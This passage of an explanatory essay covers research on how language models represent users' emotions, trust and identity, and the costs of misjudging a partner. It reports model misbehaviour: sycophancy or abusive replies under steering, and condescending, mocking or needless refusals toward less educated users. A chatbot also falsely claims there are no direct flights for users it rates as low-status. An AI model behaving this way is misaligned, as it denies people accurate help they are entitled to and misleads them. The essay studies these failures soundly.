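The arrangement of the vectors also resembles how people judge emotions. The vectors differ most in how pleasant the emotion is, and next most in how intense it is. For 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues put little weight on this result because they expect a much simpler program would find a similar arrangement from the emotion words alone.

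These findings all come from one model, which also wrote the stories. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) studied three families of open models, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They used artificial sentences that expressed the same content in different emotions to find a direction for each emotion, then found the directions again in eight collections of human writing, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and old German plays.

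To compare two directions, they used cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The average similarity between the artificial and human versions of the emotion directions was 0.83 or higher for every model, with a maximum of 0.94, and it was about as high in other languages as in English. So an emotion has roughly the same direction in very different kinds of text. It is much harder to identify the emotion in a single passage of human writing, where classifiers that used these directions were right only 39% to 47% of the time.

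Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that Claude's vectors fall short of emotions. They say emotions in living beings serve both to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the creature deals with it. They accept that the model tracks the emotional significance of a conversation. But the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain studies have not found one consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion. A single steady vector for fear therefore looks to them more like knowledge of what fear is than like fear.

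This is less of a problem for a partner model than for the claim that Claude has emotions. An assistant needs to recognise that the engineer is angry, but it doesn't need to be angry itself to do so. Goldenberg and Gross themselves conclude that the system has learned to represent emotional concepts, which is all the argument needs here. Their contrast with the brain may also be too sharp. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be computed however much the stories differ, so the vector doesn't show that the model processes fear the same way every time.

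### Whose emotion is it?

An assistant that registers the engineer's anger also needs to distinguish it from its own reply. To find out whether a model separates the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had it write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion. For example, an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then extracted vectors for the person's emotion and for the assistant's emotion, once from the person's turns and once from the assistant's.

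The vector for a person's anger while the person speaks was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger while the assistant speaks. The vector for the other party's anger was also much the same whoever was speaking. But the vectors for the present speaker's anger and the other party's anger were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to 0.

The directions work rather like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is talking. They are not specific to the user or the assistant, since the researchers got very similar vectors when they replaced those labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

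Near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. It counts for more here because the 171 emotions have the same pattern of similarities in both sets, with fear near anxiety, for example. Steering with the two sets also had different effects. When the user wrote only "Hi, Claude", adding the present speaker's fear made the model write that it didn't know what to do and needed help. Adding the other speaker's fear made it tell the user, "You're safe." Adding the other speaker's anger made it apologise.

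So the direction for the other speaker's emotion seems to contain some of the model's reaction to it. The researchers looked for the present-speaker emotions that were closest to each other-speaker emotion:

| Other speaker's emotion | Closest emotions in the present speaker (cosine similarity) |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Proud | Amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) |
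| Afraid | Valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
| Nervous | Impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| Loving | Grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |
| Happy | Astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) |

The top row is worrying when an assistant has a correct warning to give. If the assistant reads the engineer's four words as anger, and anger in a partner goes with being sorry and docile, it may back down before it has considered the wall. But single rows aren't very reliable. Hardly anyone responds to a happy person with disgust, and some of the steered replies to "Hi, Claude" made no sense. The similarities are also modest. And since the same model wrote the dialogues, it may have written more convincing ones when it predicted that the two emotions would go together.

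A clearer pattern across all the emotions was that intense emotions in one speaker tended to go with calmer ones in the other (a correlation of −0.47), as when someone speaks quietly to a person who is shouting. The pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was barely correlated (0.07).

A conversation can also involve people who aren't taking part, such as the client in an email that the engineer pastes. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions. When either person was mentioned again, the reading for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's stayed low. The model can therefore connect an emotion with the right person, at least when each person's emotion is stated explicitly in the text.

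### The words for regard

Anger and calm are reactions to what has just happened, whereas trust and appraisal respect are longer-lasting attitudes to someone. The engineer can therefore be furious with an assistant even though she trusts its sums, or calm with one whose sums she always redoes. Emotions are still some evidence of attitudes, since a person who is often suspicious of the assistant's figures probably doesn't trust it, but many emotions are compatible with either trust or distrust.

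The 171 words in Sofroniew and colleagues' appendix don't include "admiring", "trusting" or "respectful", or the nouns that go with them. This is what the list has instead:

- For contempt, it has "contemptuous", "disdainful" and "scornful".
- Near admiration, it has "awestruck", "amazed", "inspired", "grateful" and "thankful".
- Near distrust, it has "suspicious", "skeptical", "paranoid" and "vigilant".
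- For someone who feels disrespected, it has "insulted", "offended" and "humiliated".

The list has direct words for two of the four reactions in the stereotype content model, contempt and envy, and "sympathetic" and "compassionate" are close to a third, pity. It has no obvious match for the fourth, admiration.

It would be hard to build a vector for respect from the vectors for related emotions. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups, "awestruck" and "amazed" fell into a group labelled fear and overwhelm, while "inspired", "grateful" and "thankful" were in another with "loving" and "kind". The three words for contempt were in the group for hostile anger. Reversing the contempt vector wouldn't give respect either, because a person who feels no contempt for the assistant may just be indifferent to it. Recognition respect isn't an emotion, so no emotion word could stand for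 it.

The researchers chose the words on the list, so these gaps don't show that the model lacks the concepts. The researchers say the same method would extract many other concepts, and someone could run it on "admiring". That would produce a vector for admiration in stories, though, and it would still have to pass the checks on whose admiration it was and for whom.

Trust and respect do appear elsewhere in the appendix, among the 64 activities that the model had to choose between. "Be trusted with something important to someone" had the third-highest rating, at 2,465. "Have your competence doubted or questioned" had 1,162, and being treated purely as a tool, with no acknowledgment, had 984. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the model would choose being trusted over being doubted more than 99.9% of the time:

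1 / (1 + 10^((1162 − 2465)/400)) ≈ 0.9994

The model clearly distinguishes descriptions of being trusted from descriptions of being doubted, but this doesn't show that it can detect whether the person it is talking to trusts it.

The researchers also tried messages in which a user states an attitude outright. One said, "I trust you. You've never let me down." Another said that the user should never have trusted a stupid machine, and a third ordered the assistant to stop correcting the user because the user was the human. The researchers used a separate set of vectors for these messages, representing emotions that a speaker has reason to feel but doesn't express. The reading for unexpressed anger rose in the assistant's replies to the hostile messages, while the ordinary reading for anger did not. But the reading for unexpressed anger also rose after some strongly positive messages, which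 the researchers can't explain. It measures how the model portrays the assistant's reaction, and a reaction to an insult needn't include any estimate of the user's trust.

Trust is partly a belief about what someone can do, so emotion vectors may be the wrong place to look for it. Sofroniew and colleagues mention work by Zhu and colleagues, who could read information about characters' beliefs from a model's activations. Changing those activations changed how well the model did on tests of reasoning about what others believe. A model might therefore represent a person's belief that its arithmetic is unreliable without representing any emotion.

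A researcher could use people's own ratings to test whether a language model encodes their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants rated their trust in the assistant after every problem. If a language model played the assistant in such an experiment, the researcher could record its activations before each answer and train a probe to predict the next rating. The probe would need to outperform a classifier given only the text. It would also need to outperform Srinivasan and Thomason's best estimate from the record of past problems, because otherwise its predictions might reflect only the assistant's recent mistakes.

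### Remembering how she felt

Trust that forms over weeks should survive one cheerful message. The emotion vectors, which Sofroniew and colleagues call local, don't persist like that. If the assistant stops to write a story about a frightened sailor, the readings reflect the sailor's emotions, and may go back to reflecting the assistant's own tone when the story ends.

The researchers also looked for a signal that stays on for as long as a character has an emotion. They generated dialogues in which an introduction described what one speaker felt, and trained a classifier to tell 15 emotions apart from the activations on that speaker's lines. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues that the classifier had not seen, it did much better:

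| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76% |
| Talks about something neutral | 39% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 83% |

These figures may not hold outside the artificial dialogues, though they are impressive, especially where the speaker's words didn't reveal the emotion. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran the classifier on ordinary documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. The introductions to those dialogues may also have helped, since they stated what the speaker felt before the speaker said anything, and a model working with the engineer would have no such introduction.

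The model may still be able to keep track of her despite this failure. Language models have an attention mechanism, which lets them draw on any earlier part of the conversation as they produce each new token. A model doesn't have to carry her annoyance through every sentence if it can retrieve it when it matters. The researchers suggest this as one explanation of their result. The other is that the signal exists in a form too complicated for their classifier to detect.

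One of their experiments fits the idea of looking back. In two versions of a message, a user says that things in their marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The versions differ only a little in the late layers during the party description. Just before the reply, the difference becomes large again, and the reading for "happy" is much higher in the good version. The information about the marriage had therefore stayed available to the model through a passage where it wasn't needed.

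To estimate the engineer's trust, the model would have to combine several events and weight them suitably, not just find one earlier remark. She accepted two corrections this morning, redid a sum by hand after the mix-up and has just refused to change her figure. The table-clearing robot combines events with an explicit rule for updating θ, but these experiments don't show a language model doing anything similar. Attention is also limited to text in the model's context, so if yesterday's mix-up happened in another conversation and the system kept no record of it, the assistant can't allow for it today.

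### Before the reply

Every assistant turn opens with the same marker, so any difference in the activations there must come from the conversation so far, including whatever the model is preparing to write. Sofroniew and colleagues took readings at this marker for eight user messages that a sensible reply would answer in a different tone. In one, the user had been having chest pains for weeks and was sure they were nothing to worry about.

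The readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those at the marker (r = 0.11), so the marker readings did not just repeat the user's. The marker readings predicted those over the first 20 tokens of the reply (r = 0.87) much better than the readings from the user's message did (r = 0.59), accounting for about 76% of the variation compared with 35%. The sample was only eight messages, but this difference is large.

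The reading at the marker therefore indicates the tone the assistant is about to take, but it is a poor guide to what the model has registered about the user. The "loving" reading rose at the marker for all eight messages, whether the user was complaining that the last answer had been useless or marvelling that honey never spoils, so an assistant can't learn much about this engineer from it.

The second function that Goldenberg and Gross describe is harder to satisfy. When a person is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body gets ready to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's emotion vectors do nothing like this, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. But that structure doesn't seem to rule out similar changes. Which earlier words the model draws on depends on its activations, so an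 emotion vector could change which ones it uses. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, so their results don't settle whether this happens.

The standard can be adapted to trust. An assistant that just adds "I understand your concern" when a user seems doubtful has changed only its wording. If it used an estimate of the engineer's distrust, it would also go back to the drawings more often, check its units before answering and show its working, even after she became friendly again. *Trust Between AI Agents* found a similar change in the opposite direction, with capable models checking a proven teammate's work less.

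### Turning warmth up and down

The emotion vectors affect how the assistant treats people. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with users who made very unlikely claims, and scored the replies for sycophancy and needless harshness. Steering the model towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from any of these made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

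One user wrote that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model disagreed politely and suggested testing this by painting something specific, dating it and sealing it in front of a witness. When steered toward "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift and advised the user to paint joy and healing. When steered away from "loving", it made most of the same points as the unsteered reply but more bluntly, under headings such as "Pattern matching gone wrong". When steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and told them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

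The same link appeared without steering when another user believed that their late grandfather was communicating by making the lights flicker. The "loving" reading was high while the model wrote that the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, and dropped when the model then explained that brains are very good at finding patterns.

These experiments changed the emotion in the assistant's own voice, so they don't show that it uses an estimate of the user's feelings. Adding "loving", for example, makes the assistant sound loving but doesn't indicate that the user is fond of it. Steering with the other speaker's emotion gives more relevant evidence. The user had only said hello, but the model reassured them when steered with fear and apologised when steered with anger. That experiment used a single short greeting and tested emotions, not trust or respect.

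The trade-off between flattery and harshness resembles the paternalism trap that Pulipaka and colleagues described. That trap was less severe when they asked for both accuracy and warmth. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest a similar approach to training, with a trusted adviser as the ideal.

Adjusting a single emotion vector probably won't make the assistant agree with the engineer only when she is right. Turning down "loving" would make it less supportive whether her figure was right or wrong, because the vector carries no information about the beam. The designer has to make the assistant's agreement depend on the drawings, and then doesn't need to limit its warmth.

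## What goes wrong when the machine misjudges its partner

A language model can infer a good deal about the engineer from her messages, but some of what it infers will be wrong. It can make three kinds of mistake. It may misjudge how strong her attitude is, for instance by rating her trust in its arithmetic at 6 out of 7 when it is really 3. It may misread her attitude, taking compliance for trust, politeness for respect or silence for agreement. Or it may treat her as a typical member of some group that she resembles.

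More evidence doesn't always correct these mistakes. If the machine has misjudged only how strong an attitude is, watching the person for longer will usually correct it. Watching for longer can make things worse if the machine has mistaken one attitude for another. For example, a machine that measures trust by counting thank-yous becomes more confident in its mistake with every polite message. A group stereotype can persist even after the person says plainly that it doesn't fit them.

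### What a wrong estimate of trust costs

The wrong amount of trust can lead to a worse result, as the wine glass in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing task shows. Clearing the glass is worth 3 points, and breaking it is worth −9. Of the two invented partners described earlier, the trusting one, who gives the robot a 95% chance of success (b = 0.95), lets it take the glass 91.7% of the time. The wary one (b = 0.70) does so 35.4% of the time.

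A robot that never drops anything, and assumes that its partner is the trusting one, expects 0.917 × 3 = 2.75 points from reaching for the glass at once. If the partner is in fact wary, it gets 0.354 × 3 = 1.06. For a robot that breaks the glass nine times in ten, each permission is worth −7.8 points, so the expected result is about −7.2 with the trusting partner and −2.8 with the wary one. In general, if the robot succeeds with probability p, a permission is worth

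3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9

points, and multiplying this by the chance of permission gives the expected result:

| Robot succeeds | Value of a permission | Trusting partner | Wary partner | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2.75 | 1.06 | Overestimating trust |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.65 | 0.64 | Overestimating trust |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 50% | −3 | −2.75 | −1.06 | Underestimating trust |
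| 10% | −7.8 | −7.15 | −2.76 | Underestimating trust |

When the person lets the robot carry on, the team gains above 75% and loses below it. So above 75%, the worse mistake is for the robot to overestimate the person's trust and reach for the glass too soon. Below 75%, it is worse to underestimate that trust and rely on the person to step in.

The loss from misjudging a partner is how much worse the robot did than it could have done, which is not quite the same as how far it fell short of its expectation. Suppose that clearing the bottles first would have raised the wary partner's b to 0.85 (another invented value). The chance of permission would then be 77%, which is worth 2.31 points, so the reliable robot that went straight for the glass lost about 1.2 points. The robot loses nothing if it mistakes a trusting partner for a wary one, because it then clears the bottles first, and the team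 has to clear them at some point anyway.

Suppose the robot that breaks most glasses can warn people only by dropping bottles, and that dropping three would lower the trusting partner's b to 0.70. At the reduced value that bottles had in that simulation, the robot would lose at most 0.9 points by dropping them and save 4.4. If it mistook this partner for a wary one, it would skip the warning and end up about 3.5 points worse off than if it had given it. The opposite mistake, warning a partner who is already wary, would waste at most 0.9 points.

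Which mistake a robot should guard against depends on how reliable the robot is. When Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that broke the glass nine times in ten and couldn't fail on purpose, its best policy was to reach for the glass first, because people are most likely to intervene at the start. The opposite order worked for the reliable robot. If the unreliable robot planned as though it were reliable and cleared the bottles first, the wary partner would let it take the glass 77% of the time instead of 35%, and the expected loss would rise from 2.8 points to 6.0.

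The assistant is in the same position. Wrongly assuming that the engineer will accept a load figure without seeing the calculations is the worse mistake if its figures are nearly always right, but if they are often wrong, it is worse to wrongly assume that she will check them.

### Liked but not followed

Designers have good reason not to treat a person's friendliness as a sign that they will take a machine's advice, even though friendliness is fairly easy for a machine to detect. In four studies comparing humanlike and robotic AI voice agents, Sidney Scott-Sharoni found that people's ratings of an agent didn't match how they behaved towards it (*PhD Defense by Sidney Scott-Sharoni*, Georgia Tech, 2025).

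In the first study, people answered trivia questions, saw the agent's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they thought the agent was, the more they liked it but the less they changed their answers. In the second, people made moral judgements, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They again liked the humanlike agent better but went along with the robotic one more.

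The third study used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People who played with the humanlike agent cooperated less as the game went on, and retaliated even when this lowered their own score. Those who played with the robotic agent cooperated at a steady rate.

According to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), Scott-Sharoni attributes the gap to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. In her thesis, she adds that people may unconsciously expect better social conduct from a humanlike agent. That would fit the third study, where participants punished the humanlike agent for letting them down.

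Georgia Tech researchers conclude that a robotic manner is better when safety depends on people complying. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The fourth study, in a simulated self-driving car, came closest to a real safety problem, but neither agent consistently got people to comply, though people still preferred the humanlike one. Compliance is also only good when the advice is good. In the second study, people complied more with the robotic agent whether or not it was moral, so its manner would have made them more likely to follow bad advice too.

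A humanlike voice may also matter less in other settings. *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, a 2023 study, put one voice-only agent into each of twenty teams with at least three people, and varied how helpful the agent was and how human it sounded. Its helpfulness significantly affected people's trust and the team's performance. How human it sounded had no significant effect on either, though twenty teams are too few to rule out a modest one.

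Liking and influence can also go together. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people preferred sycophantic chatbots, which made them surer they were right. But those chatbots didn't ask anyone to change their mind. An assistant that has to tell the engineer about a wall needs to know whether she acts on corrections she doesn't welcome, and it can't learn that from how warmly she responds to compliments.

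The machine can misread a refusal just as easily. Someone who turns down good advice may distrust the machine, or may think too highly of their own work. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that overestimating their own competence can keep people from relying on AI when they should. If this is why the engineer refuses, it would help to show her how accurate her own figures have been.

Silence is even weaker evidence. Suppose the assistant mentions the wall and she moves on to another beam without answering. To use invented numbers, suppose she would do this 80% of the time if she agreed and meant to fix the sheet later, and 60% of the time if she disagreed or hadn't read the message. If the assistant initially put the chance that she agrees at 50%, it should now raise it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%, which is still far from certain.

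### When a polite answer isn't meant literally

Signs of respect also differ between cultures. In Iran, good manners often require people to say something other than what they mean, a custom called taarof. A taxi driver may tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting, the CEO should accept it, because refusing could seem disrespectful. We can therefore learn very little from these responses about whether the first employee wants coffee or the CEO likes the drink.

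*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested five language models on 450 role-plays, checking their replies against the norms of taarof, Iranian ritual politeness. The models got 76–93% right where taarof would have been out of place, but only 34–42% where it was expected. People with no Iranian background did about as well as the best model (42.3%), while heritage speakers got 60.0% and native speakers 81.8%.

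An automatic classifier of general politeness rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. A designer who used that classifier to measure respect would think the model was doing better than it was.

Scores were much higher when the scenarios were written in Persian. DeepSeek V3's score, for example, rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, so it evidently had some knowledge of taarof that it didn't use in English. All five models are old, and newer ones may do better. The study mainly tested what the models said, though about a quarter of the scenarios required them to recognise a ritual offer or invitation and respond to it properly.

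Guessing people's manners from their names would be the wrong way to deal with this. Even native speakers departed from the expected reply almost one time in five, and someone with a Persian name may never use taarof at work. An assistant that ignored an engineer's plain "no" because of her surname would replace a mistake about her attitude with a wrong assumption about her customs.

### The wrong person

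Language models infer who their users are without being asked. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations between three small open models and users who wanted advice on topics such as food and hobbies. Only some of the users began by stating their age, gender, race or social class. The researchers used probes, among other methods, to track which group the model placed the user in during the conversation.

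When users hadn't said who they were, stereotyped interests shifted the models' guesses about them, particularly about gender and race. For several groups, this happened even when users had stated their identity. In one example, a user said he was a man and talked about designing clothes, and the model inferred that he was a woman. Steering the model's activations towards the group the user had named countered the effect.

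To measure the model's view of a user, the researchers added a sentence beginning "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. This prompts the model to guess, so the measurement may exaggerate how far the model had already formed a view. The users' messages also came from templates.

Real people have had similar experiences. Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had 19 people talk to a chatbot while probes displayed how it represented them. After six turns, this representation was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man who had said nothing about his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses.

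A machine can also place someone in the right group and still misjudge them. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to invented students in India and the United States. The models tended to give simpler explanations to poorer students, disabled students and Indian students taught in Hindi or a regional language. The gap between explanations for the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 school grades.

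The most worrying results are for students at the Indian Institutes of Technology. These schools are very hard to get into, so admission is good evidence of ability, yet the models gave poor or lower-caste students there explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than those they gave privileged classmates.

The measure is rather crude, because it averages three readability formulas. One of them, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, is

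0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

so making every sentence six or seven words longer would raise it by 2.55 grades without adding a harder idea. Some students might learn more from the shorter sentences. The study therefore shows that the models treated students differently because of their background, but not that anyone learned less.

### A low rating that makes itself true

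An assistant that underrates its partner can cause the poor performance that seems to confirm its rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two engineers are equally good at checking. Each catches 80% of the errors in a batch of sheets if the assistant shows her all the relevant documents, and 40% if it shows her half. The assistant shows all the documents to anyone it rates at 70% or above and half to everyone else, to avoid wasting their time. After each batch, it updates an engineer's rating by averaging the old rating with the percentage of errors she just caught.

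One engineer starts with a rating of 80%. She sees every document, catches 80% of the errors and keeps her rating. The other starts at 60%. She sees half the documents and catches 40% of the errors, so her rating falls to 50%, then 45%, and eventually settles near 40%. Both ratings now predict the next score correctly, so nobody would find the mistake by checking the assistant's predictions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses the term performative prediction for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

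If the assistant showed the second engineer everything for just two batches, her rating would rise from 40% to 60% and then to 70%. After that, the assistant's own rule would bring it back towards 80%.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop in AI systems, but not all of it. The best evidence is for the first step, in which the machine tells people less because it rates them lower. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the user had little education or wasn't a native English speaker. Accuracy fell most when both were true.

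One of the models, Claude 3 Opus, refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when the user wasn't described. It sometimes refused questions that it answered correctly for other users. It told one user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. These models are old, and the researchers accept that their descriptions of users may have been caricatures.

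Yida Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed the model's internal representation of the user without changing the question. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when they set the user's social status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant who made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that models steered users from poorer backgrounds away from prestigious universities, even though many of them offer scholarships.

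The effect doesn't always run in this direction. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested two newer open models. When users said they were Black, the models refused more often. But when the request imitated African American or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero. The answers to these requests were slightly closer to a reference text, though more negative on subjects such as politics and religion. A model may react in opposite ways to what people say about themselves and to how they write.

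There is much less evidence that people then contribute less because the machine gave them less information. Poole-Dayan and colleagues predict a negative cycle in which the people who may depend most on these tools get the worst information, but they measured only the answers. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) describes a related cycle in education, where relying on AI weakens students' thinking and confidence, so they rely on it more. That cycle starts with students' dependence, not with a machine underestimating them, and part of the evidence is what students wrote about their own habits.

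A machine may also give less weight to what a low-ranking partner contributes. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, an argument from a low-status agent persuaded the model Qwen 25% of the time, while the same argument from a high-status agent persuaded it nearly 31% of the time. However, both parties were AI agents.

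For AI systems, the complete loop is still a prediction, but a plausible one, because some designers already let a machine's rating of people decide which tasks they get. An experimenter could test it by giving equally able people random starting ratings and watching whether their ratings and the quality of their work become more unequal.

### What the remedies cost

A machine that is unsure about its partner can ask. Chen and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people, among other things, how far they could count on the robot to do its job. Asking can correct all three kinds of mistake, but it takes time, and people may give a polite answer instead of a true one.

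Asking a partner "How far do you trust me?" is also often unnecessary, since the reliable robot should clear the bottles first whether its partner is trusting or wary. A question like "Has the wall been dropped?" is worth asking because the answer changes what the assistant does.

Another remedy is to show people the estimate and let them correct it. Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social status, each with a confidence percentage. If a user changed an estimate, the system altered the model's activations to match and wrote a new answer. Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to control them (6.00), and ten said their trust depended on how accurate the estimates were.

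But five people felt uncomfortable that the chatbot was drawing such conclusions about them, and seven worried about their privacy. One pointed out that a poor person might not like having to mark themselves as poor. The participants were mostly students and researchers, so they weren't the people a low rating is most likely to hurt. A rating of someone's work would probably be even more awkward. Few engineers would like to read that the assistant rates their checking at 40%, especially in front of junior colleagues.

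The dashboard also revealed a problem that correcting the chatbot's assumptions about a user can't solve. One woman got better answers when she set her gender to male. She needed a system that would answer her just as well when it knew she was a woman.

A machine can instead choose an action that does well under several estimates. For a reliable robot, "bottles first" is such an action. For the engineer, it would be a respectful reply asking whether the wall has gone, which works whatever her reason for refusing. This remedy needs no questions or dashboard, but it gives up whatever the machine could have gained by adapting to the person. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, explanations generally helped more when the assistant timed them to people's trust than when it gave them on every problem. "Bottles first" also protects the robot only from mistakes about its partner, and it makes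 things worse if the robot is wrong about its own reliability.

The designer can also set a minimum of recognition respect that the assistant owes everyone, whatever it estimates about them. It would answer each person's question as accurately as it can, give any warning with the reasons, and leave them the decisions that are theirs. It could use its estimates only to add to this, for instance by explaining more to a trainee. Claude's refusals to less educated users would have broken such a rule. The rule would also have prevented the loop between the two engineers if it had entitled both to see all the documents from the start.

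The floor wastes some of an expert's time, because she has to skim past reasons she doesn't need. A large project may also have far too many documents to show everybody, so someone has to decide what the floor includes. The floor should set what people get and leave the wording open, since taarof shows that a polite phrase in one culture can be a blunder in another. It also won't protect the glass, because a robot can treat its partner with perfect respect and still be wrong about whether she will step in.

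Even so, designers should probably start with the floor, because it limits the harm from mistakes nobody has noticed. Asking the person depends on an honest answer, and showing them the estimate depends on their spotting the error. Designers can then use the other remedies where the machine has to predict what its partner will do.

### Doing without a partner model

If estimates cause this much trouble, a designer might prefer a machine with no model of its partner. Such a machine couldn't stereotype anyone or exploit its partner's trust by working out how far that trust goes, and it would have no personal profile to leak.

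A language model may form a model of its partner even if its designer left one out of the plan, and the designer won't know what that partner model contains. Nobody designed the chatbot that Yida Chen and colleagues studied to record its users' education or social status, but their probes could read both from its activations. To suppress a partner model, the designer would first have to find it, which means measuring the attributes they wanted the machine to ignore.

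Even a machine without a partner model relies on assumptions about the people it works with. The short-sighted robot in the table-clearing experiments treated people's trust in it as fixed, and its teams scored lower. A fixed rule of clearing the bottles first might have done better without estimating anyone's trust. But such a rule depends on its designer's knowledge of how people usually react to robots, which is a model of the average partner made in advance.

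Treating everyone alike can also leave some people worse off. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two randomised trials in high-school physics. Strong students gained more from AI help they could request, while weaker students gained more from personalised recommendations. A tutor with no information about its students would have to use one method for all of them or let them choose, and they may not know which suits them. The researchers grouped students by how well they did, which is a much better reason to treat them differently than their parents' income.

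So the proposal is right about some of the information a machine might keep about a person. Guesses about the engineer's class, schooling or nationality are of little use to the assistant, and such guesses cause most of the unfair treatment in these studies. What she has said and done on this job is far more useful. Without it, the assistant would ask her about the wall again tomorrow, even though she had already explained that the client dropped it.
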